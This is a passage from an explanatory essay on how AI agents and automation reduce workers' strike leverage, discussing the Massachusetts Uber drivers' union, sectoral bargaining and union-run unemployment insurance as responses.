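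These rights give workers less bargaining power as agents take over the work. Before the firm had any agents, a strike by all 100 workers would have stopped all of its work. Once agents do half of the work, the remaining 50 workers can stop at most the other half. If the agents can also cover three-fifths of the strikers' jobs for a while, the firm loses only a fifth of its output. The Massachusetts drivers won their union "just before the robots arrive", in the words of the headline to Willingham (2026), *Uber drivers in Massachusetts just pulled off the biggest labor win*. A drivers' strike will do less harm to Uber in a city where it can send passengers a robotaxi.

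A rival firm that never had a union can also automate freely and take the business. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* therefore favours agreements that cover a whole industry, arguing that high union membership has not always been enough to protect workers during past technological changes. An industry-wide contract would make it harder for one company to undercut another by replacing its own staff, but it would not make this harder for a foreign company.

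Unions could use the strength they have now to win payments that continue after the jobs have gone, as the musicians did with their royalty. But American unions have little strength. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports that membership is at a historic low and proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining so that they can reach many more people. Such a union could keep its members after they lost their jobs, but they could no longer strike against the employers that had replaced them, so the union would have to rely on their votes.
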